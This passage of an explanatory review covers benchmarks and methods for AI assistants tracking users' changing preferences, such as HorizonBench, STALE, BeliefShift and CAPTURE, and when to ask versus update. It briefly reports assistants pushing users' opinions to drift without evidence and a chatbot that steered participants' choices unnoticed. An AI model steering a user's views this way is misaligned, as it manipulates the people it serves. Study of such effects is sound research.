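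An assistant could instead work out what an event means when the principal mentions it and update its notes then. Li and colleagues tried a version of this in which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations, took notes with an instruction to record any changed preference and the reason for it, and answered from the notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% with notes, compared with 27.0% when it read the conversations directly, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%, compared with 58.0%. A model that doesn't recognize a change while taking notes can record the old preference and leave out the evidence against it.

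*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that also keeps a history of its revisions. Each entry in the history holds the old note, the new note, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. In the benchmark's preference section, agents answer 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users who change their minds repeatedly. The revision history raised average accuracy across eight models from 47.3% to 49.0%. GPT-5.5 went from 40.0% to 43.8%, and the best model, Kimi K2.6, from 51.5% to 55.5%.

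Assistants can keep the evidence of a changed preference and still answer questions about it incorrectly. In one analysis by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary memory held all the evidence needed for 92.2% of the questions about how a preference developed over time, but the agent answered only 46.6% of those questions correctly. Having the right conversations wasn't enough in HorizonBench's test with shortened histories either.

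### Changed facts, routines and preferences

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether a model notices that a later remark has made an earlier one invalid without contradicting it. Their 400 scenarios cover facts, conditions and routines as well as preferences. Suppose the principal has said that she cycles to the butcher every Saturday, and later mentions that she broke her leg. The benchmark checks three abilities, which in this example would be:

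- Recognizing the change: does she still cycle to the butcher?
- Resisting an outdated assumption: what should she put in her bicycle basket on Saturday?
- Acting on the change: when she asks for a shopping plan, does the assistant suggest delivery?

The best model scored 55.2% overall on *STALE*. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a question, which is a particular risk for an assistant because people phrase requests out of habit. They also had trouble seeing how one change affects related memories. *STALE* is a broader test than HorizonBench, but it isn't specifically about preferences, since it also covers changes in circumstances, such as a broken leg that affects how the principal can shop but not what she wants to eat.

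*MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, also tests whether a memory system revises the facts that depend on one that has changed. In some cases, the system should recognize that an old answer has become uncertain. That would often be the best response to the cardiologist's warning, since the principal may decide to ignore it.

### Agents that have to act

In the benchmarks above, the model mostly answers questions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as ordering food or booking travel for 56 invented users. Between tasks, preferences can appear, disappear or change, and the agent sees new conversations along with records of searches, orders and reviews. Many of these records are irrelevant or misleading. This is closer to the dinner assistant's work, which also requires inferring preferences from orders.

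The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of the tasks when given the full history, 45.4% when it kept its own notes and 43.0% when it used retrieval. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of the tasks. Keeping notes helped several weaker models, perhaps because they handle long histories less well.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the agents noticed changes. Even when the researchers gave the agents the users' true preferences, the Claude models averaged 51.2%, compared with 46.0% when they had to infer those preferences. The researchers found that agents often chose popular items over ones that suited the user. An agent can know that the principal has given up meat and still order the top-rated burger. The agents were also poor at recognizing when they lacked information. On tasks that required them to ask the user or look something up first, the Claude models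 averaged 27.4%.

### Opinions that change with and without evidence

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark covering opinions about health, politics, personal values and products over 10 to 50 conversations. A user may keep an opinion, revise it after learning something new or contradict an earlier statement. In other conversations, the user gets no new evidence, but the assistant has an opportunity to push them toward a different view. The benchmark is meant to separate reasoned changes of opinion from those caused by the assistant.

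For changes based on evidence, the score is

1 − (distance from the model's estimate to the new opinion) / (distance from the old opinion to the new one)

A model scores 0 if its estimate stays at the principal's old opinion and 1 if it matches the new opinion exactly. For example, if the principal's approval of eating meat falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the model estimates it at 0.5, the model scores 0.5.

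Across seven models, Myakala and colleagues found that those that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that stuck to the facts missed real changes of opinion. This trade-off resembles the one between false alarms and detection delay. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may handle it better.

The distinction between evidence and influence also leaves out some changes. The principal may lose her taste for meat without learning anything new or being pushed by the assistant. Because the dialogues are scripted, the benchmark can't measure whether a model would change someone's mind.

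### Real dialogues and role-play

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is built from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In one task, a model receives notes about a user and a new dialogue, and has to keep, add or modify notes accordingly. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.779. This was not far below the 0.844 agreement between two human annotators on the same kind of task, although the paper describes the model's score as a ceiling that even the strongest models hit. GPT-5.2 also wrote the material for this task, with human checks, which may have helped its score.

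People's remarks in conversation don't always reflect their own preferences, because they also write fiction, play roles and ask on behalf of others. If the principal asks for help with a story about a vegan detective, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she has stopped eating meat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept real and fictional information apart in 83.6% of such cases, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 30.0%. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 26.0% on its own, and all seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues added to it lowered its score, since storing more remarks also means storing more misleading ones.

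The results on retrieval agree with those from HorizonBench. When there were many irrelevant notes, word matching found the relevant one only 21% of the time, and a method based on meaning found it 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash still found it 94% of the time when reading through 1,000 irrelevant notes. But the relevant note in this task bears directly on the request, so a strong model could do well here and still miss a less directly related note, such as the cardiologist's warning.

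### Keeping several explanations open

Most memory systems store one current account of the user. *HyperTrace*, a method that Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, introduce, keeps five hypotheses in ordinary language, each with a weight. When the user picks one of several replies, a language model estimates how appealing each reply would be if a given hypothesis were true. The logistic choice model turns these estimates into probabilities, and the update is

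new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the user's choice under that hypothesis

Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the principal loves meat and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she wants to eat healthily. She then picks a lentil recipe over a steak recipe, a choice with a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. After this one choice, the two hypotheses have equal weight. A system with only one hypothesis about her would have to either ignore the choice or overwrite what it knew.

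At the end of a conversation, the method blends the new weights into its long-term memory. Their share grows with the number of informative choices and with how clearly one hypothesis leads. It is about 95% after three informative choices if one hypothesis is far ahead. Long-term memory can follow a real change quickly, but a passing mood may also overwrite it. To limit the damage, the method stores hypotheses by topic.

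*HyperTrace* correctly predicted 61% of the later choices of 50 real people from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, compared with 54% for the best alternative. On 50 simulated users, it predicted 38%, against 30% for the best alternative. It skipped about half of the real users' messages because they carried no evidence about preferences, and its accuracy fell to 51% when it had to use them all. These results support keeping several explanations open, but the experiment doesn't test whether the method detects a lasting shift. The method also requires explicit choices between replies, so it couldn't learn directly from a remark, such as one about a cardiologist.

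### Scripted changes and real people

Real people play only a limited part in these tests:

| Test | Users | Changes in preferences or opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | Simulated | Generated, at a rate based on a survey of real people |
| *EvoArena*, preference part | Simulated | Generated |
| *VitaBench 2.0* | Invented profiles | Scripted |
| *BeliefShift* | 40% of dialogues written by people, the rest generated | Scripted |
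| *AlpsBench* | Real chatbot users | Written by GPT-5.2 and checked by people |
| *HyperTrace* on PRISM | Real participants | Not identified |

None of these benchmarks follows a real person through a known change of preference. Scripted changes are probably easier to infer than real ones, because the model that writes a HorizonBench event is told to make it a plausible cause of every new preference. In real life, the same event can leave one person's preferences unchanged and shift another's in an unexpected direction.

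Preferences also change more often in the benchmarks than in real life. In the survey behind HorizonBench, most events brought no large change, whereas 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a changed preference. Training an assistant to score well on such questions could teach it to infer a change from almost every life event. For example, it might stop buying steak because the principal mentioned her cardiologist, even if she planned to keep eating it.

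## What to do when a shift is suspected: wait, ask, test or update

An assistant that suspects a preference shift can go wrong by updating or by doing nothing. It may stop buying steak for someone who still wants it, or keep buying it after her preference has changed. It can ask, but that interrupts a principal who delegated dinner so that she wouldn't have to think about it.

### When a question pays

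Suppose the evidence so far puts the probability that the principal's preferences have changed at 0.4. The remaining 0.6 covers guests, prices, the order of the menu and chance. Either error costs 10 in some unit of inconvenience, a question costs 1, and her answer is wrong 10% of the time. The expected losses are:

- Keep the old estimate: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- Update: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Ask and follow the answer: 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2

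Asking halves the loss. When both errors cost the same, a question pays if

cost of the question + P(wrong answer) × cost of an error < P(best guess is wrong) × cost of an error

With the costs above, this holds as long as the probability of a change is between 20% and 80%. At a probability of 40%, asking is no longer worthwhile if the question costs 3 or more, if answers are wrong at least 30% of the time, or if an error costs less than about 3.3. If the probability of a change is below 10%, even a free question is useless, because a change would still be less likely than not after a "yes".

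Such low probabilities are common. In the HorizonBench survey by Li and colleagues, 17.5% of life events came with a large change, and even then only 2.6 of the six related ratings moved on average. The chance that a given related preference changed with a life event is therefore only about 8%. An assistant that asks about steak whenever something happens in the principal's life would waste most of its questions, so it should wait until her behavior adds evidence. If chance is the only other explanation and she starts picking each dish half the time, it takes about nine evenings on average to raise the probability of a shift from 8% to 40%.

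Waiting also has an expected loss. Suppose that shopping by an outdated preference loses 0.3 an evening, or about 10 a month. Suppose also that the friends whose absence might explain the fall have just moved back, so her next dinners will test that explanation. Waiting two weeks then loses 0.4 × 14 × 0.3, or about 1.7, on average. The assistant would still guess wrong about 11% of the time afterward, which adds 1.1. The total loss of 2.8 is lower than for deciding at once but higher than for asking. If the friends stay away, waiting is worse still, because more evenings without guests can't show whether guests were the reason.

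This approach values a question by how much its answer improves later decisions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) connects it to Eric Horvitz's design principles for interactive systems, which recommend using dialog to resolve key uncertainties while considering the drawbacks of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to calculate a question's value. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer under each, and asks only if the expected improvement over acting now outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

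In simulated cooking tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, the first assistant asked less and relied on their corrections. A dinner assistant could likewise put lentils on Tuesday's plan, point out the change, and let the principal swap the dish. But the users in these tests were language models, and a real principal may not bother to correct a dinner she only mildly dislikes.

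### Stakes and reversibility

The two errors rarely cost the same. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should update when the probability of a change exceeds

cost of acting on a false change / (cost of acting on a false change + cost of missing a real one)

Asking is the best option in a middle range, where the probability of a shift is too high to wait and too low to update. The table fixes the loss from asking at 1 and the error rate of answers at 10%; the other losses are illustrative.

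| Decision | Cost of acting on a false change | Cost of missing a real change | Ask if the probability is | Update without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's dinner | 1 | 1 | Never | 50% |
| The week's shopping | 10 | 10 | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| Giving up a place with a butcher who has a waiting list | 40 | 10 | 38% to 95% | 95% |
| Using meat broth when she may have given up meat for religious reasons | 2 | 100 | 1% to 7% | 7% |

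The same evidence can therefore justify different responses, depending on the decision. If the probability of a shift is 0.4, the assistant should leave tonight's menu as it is, switch to vegetarian broth, and ask before it does the week's shopping or stops using the butcher. It should be almost certain before taking a step it can't reverse. If a reversible step is available, such as pausing the delivery, a false alarm does less harm, so the assistant needs less evidence to act.

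OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, follow the same reasoning. They warn that trivial questions waste the user's time, and they suggest stating an assumption that the user can correct. They call for more caution with actions that are hard to undo, such as financial transactions.

### How CAPTURE decides

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, describe a memory system that makes this decision for each new piece of evidence in a conversation. It works in four steps:

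1. A small language model extracts any claim about a preference, along with its scope, its time frame, its source and the model's confidence. About seven in ten events contain no such claim, and training rewards the model for skipping them.
2. The system updates a running estimate of the user's state that takes into account how much time has passed.
3. It assigns a probability to each of six responses: keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a context, revise it, hold the claim until something confirms it, or ask.
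4. It asks if the probabilities are spread widely enough, and otherwise responds without interrupting the user.

The system also checks where each claim came from, because a record can contain text that the principal didn't write and that shouldn't change the assistant's account of her.

The memory has three layers, in which confidence fades at different rates unless new evidence confirms a preference. The dinner examples show what each layer might hold:

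| Layer | Dinner example | Decay rate per day | Time until confidence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Avoids meat | 0.01 | 69 days |
| Contextual | Wants meat when guests come | 0.1 | 7 days |
| Transient | Wants soup tonight | 0.5 | 1.4 days |

These times don't include a learned adjustment. The system overwrites a stable preference only after two confident statements in separate sessions or three in the same session. A claim on hold can't affect replies, and the system drops it after 14 days if nothing confirms it.

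The layers let the assistant accept a remark as true without applying it everywhere. If the principal says "no meat tonight" because a vegetarian friend is visiting, the assistant can record a preference for that situation and leave the general one alone. But the fixed rates don't suit every domain. Even a stable preference for winter stews would keep less than 3% of its confidence until the following winter. In 14 days, the principal has 14 chances to confirm a claim about dinner but only two to confirm one about Saturdays.

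Hossain and colleagues also prove when a question pays. Let e be the probability that the best decision without asking is wrong, κ the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of an error, and ε the probability of a wrong answer. If the agent follows the answer it gets, it should ask when

e > κ + ε

This is the rule from the worked example, where 0.4 > 0.1 + 0.1. It assumes both errors are equally bad and answers are equally reliable whether or not the preference changed. Hossain and colleagues measured a loss of 0.094 from delaying a reply by one turn and an 8% error rate in answers, which would put the threshold at about 17%. They present this only as an illustration, because the measured loss may not be on the same scale as the errors in the theorem. The answers also came from simulated users.

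The system uses a different rule. It asks when the entropy of the six probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, exceeds 1.24. An even split between keeping and revising a preference has an entropy of only 0.69, so the system wouldn't ask, even though its best guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes, so the threshold is the same for tonight's soup as for the butcher's waiting list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method with two that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With one of the models tested, those two methods were nearly as accurate when the assistant's first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

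### What the tests of CAPTURE found

The main test used 480 simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns. Some contained real preference changes, and others contained statements that only looked like changes, such as sarcasm, typos and weak hints.

| Memory | Genuine updates followed | Non-updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favors recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces any note that a new claim contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% |
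| Transformer with the same training labels, no layers | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE followed nearly as many genuine updates as the memory that favors recent statements, a difference that could be due to chance, and it accepted far fewer false ones. Most of that advantage comes from training on labeled examples, since an ordinary transformer trained on the same labels did almost as well. Removing the layers lowered the share of genuine updates that CAPTURE followed by 5.4 percentage points.

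Asking questions helped less. Removing it lowered the share of genuine updates that CAPTURE followed by 3.6 percentage points. The memory that replaces contradicted notes improved only from 81.5% to 82.4% when it could ask questions about as often as CAPTURE did. CAPTURE asked on 7.8% of turns. According to the benchmark's labels, 79% of its questions were appropriate, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for a question.

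Hossain and colleagues then collected conversations from 40 people, who used an assistant without personalization for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labeled every preference the system had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers replayed these histories to each memory system. CAPTURE's replies beat those of an assistant without personalization 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the memory that replaces contradicted notes. Participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 and the other memory's replies 3.8.

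The replay is better evidence than the simulated conversations, but it doesn't test how well asking works. The researchers answered each of the system's questions with the participant's stored label, so no answer was wrong. Three weeks is also a short time for lasting preferences to change.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is synthetic, that people checked only 300 of its 2,400 conversations, and that they tuned the limit on questions on their own data. Users had only hinted at most of the genuine updates that CAPTURE missed. An example would be a principal who mentions her cardiologist's worries without saying what she now wants to eat. The system is therefore weakest in the cases where an assistant would most need to suspect a change.

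### What a good question or trial separates

A question is useful if its likely answer depends on which explanation is true and the assistant would act differently under each explanation. "Would you like lentils more often?" is a weak question because the principal might say yes whether she has lost her taste for meat, distrusts the farm, or has learned to cook lentils well. "Is it meat in general, or the meat from this farm?" is better because the assistant should buy less meat in the first case and find another farm in the second. Asking why the principal made a choice usually distinguishes between more explanations than asking about the dish.

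The assistant shouldn't ask about details that wouldn't change what it does. For example, it doesn't need to know whether a documentary or a friend turned her against meat if the shopping list would be the same either way.

When the principal may not know why her choices changed, the assistant can run a trial instead of asking her. The trial should change one circumstance at a time. If the assistant switches farms in the same week that meat goes on sale and her meat share recovers, it can't tell which change caused the recovery. If it suspects that its own menu caused the apparent shift, it can randomize the order of the dishes. If it stopped offering steak two months ago, it has to offer steak again to see whether she chooses it, as in forced exploration.

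Asking is much faster than running trials only if the principal can answer reliably. If the assistant has to decide whether the principal chooses meat at 80% or 50% of dinners, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides, on average, as much evidence as about eight evenings of choices. An answer that is right 70% of the time provides only as much as about an evening and a half.

Some uncertainties are about outside facts rather than the principal. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models can tell when to save a piece of information, use it once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, a model should check a restaurant's opening hours, but it should ask what "make it like last time" means if several past occasions fit. Of the 70 test cases, 12 required a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized six to eight of them, depending on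 the prompt, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B recognized at most four. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that models can miss the need to ask.

### How well people know their own changes

People are poor at forecasting how their tastes will change. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change over a week of daily exposure. The predictions had little or no correlation with the actual changes. Most often people expected to like something less, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006) repeated the test with 20 students and 20 of their parents, who tried four unfamiliar products for eight days. The parents, despite their greater experience, predicted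 no better than the students.

Some of these errors have a consistent direction. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) presents evidence that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) found in seven studies with 3,356 participants that people underestimated how much they would enjoy repeating an experience, such as watching a movie. A principal who says she would get bored of lentils every Tuesday may therefore be wrong. The HorizonBench survey also asked participants to forecast their ratings up to 12 weeks ahead. The data would allow a test of projection bias in everyday preferences, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

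These studies are about predictions, so they don't show that people are equally bad at reporting what they like now. An assistant should prefer questions about the present or the past week, such as "Did you enjoy the stew on Tuesday?", to questions about next month. *Predicting Hunger* discusses evidence that people give their current desires too much weight when they predict what they will want later, so a principal who is asked while hungry is a poor judge of what they will want to eat next week.

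Reports about current preferences can also be unreliable. The computer scientists who chose features for research reports made noticeably different selections five months later, and few participants in the book experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them. A principal may sincerely say that she no longer likes meat when she is actually ordering lentils because they now come first on the menu.

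The question can also influence the answer. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes a finding by Daniel Read and George Loewenstein that people predicted wanting less variety once someone drew their attention to the time between servings. "You seem to have gone off meat, is that right?" invites agreement. Suppose a principal whose tastes haven't changed agrees 30% of the time, while one whose tastes have changed denies it only 5% of the time. In the worked example, the expected loss from asking then rises from 2 to 3, which halves the benefit of asking. A neutral question that offers several reasons, including "no particular reason", is safer.

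### Questions compete for attention

How much a question burdens the principal depends on how many others she gets. Under CAPTURE's limit of one question in twelve interactions, an assistant that handles ten interactions a day could ask almost daily. Frequent questions leave her supervising the dinners she wanted to delegate. At some point she will also stop reading the questions and tap answers without thinking, and those answers are wrong more often.

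In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. They account separately for the burden of notifying her, the time she spends answering and the harm from delay. An agent can search existing records before asking, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. For example, an assistant unsure whether guests are the reason for the vegetarian dinners should check the calendar first. Suppose there is an even chance that the calendar contains the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point asking is better than searching again.

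The model also implies that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early. If the dinner agent asks on Friday about meat, it can plan the rest of Sunday's menu while it waits. It can't set its question's priority alone, because the order in which the principal should answer depends on all the waiting questions. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. However, the model assumes that every answer is correct.

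An agent can also use its instructions to estimate roughly how valuable the principal's time is. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, available while working on something else, or very busy. Each question improved the results more when the user was described as busier.

### Updating so that the change can be undone

When the evidence is strong enough to update, the assistant should still keep the old preference on record. *HabitusMem* (2026) marks a withdrawn preference as retracted instead of deleting it, which lets the agent recognize the old preference in a new wording and avoid acting on it. The old record also makes a mistaken update easier to reverse, because the assistant can restore what it knew without learning it again.

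If an assistant keeps the old note, the outdated preference can still affect its recommendations. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music. The assistant finds suitable ones but connects them to the user's former interest in music from the Pacific Islands. The assistant has to label the old preference as retracted and also keep it out of its recommendations.

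An assistant should also record where a preference applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that a file of notes helped an agent keep up with changes over time but did not help it tell contexts apart. In a personal session, one user asked to work on a single task at a time, and the agent saved this as a general rule and applied it in work sessions too. An assistant that learns that the principal doesn't want meat when dining alone could make the same mistake and plan a meatless dinner for guests who expect meat.
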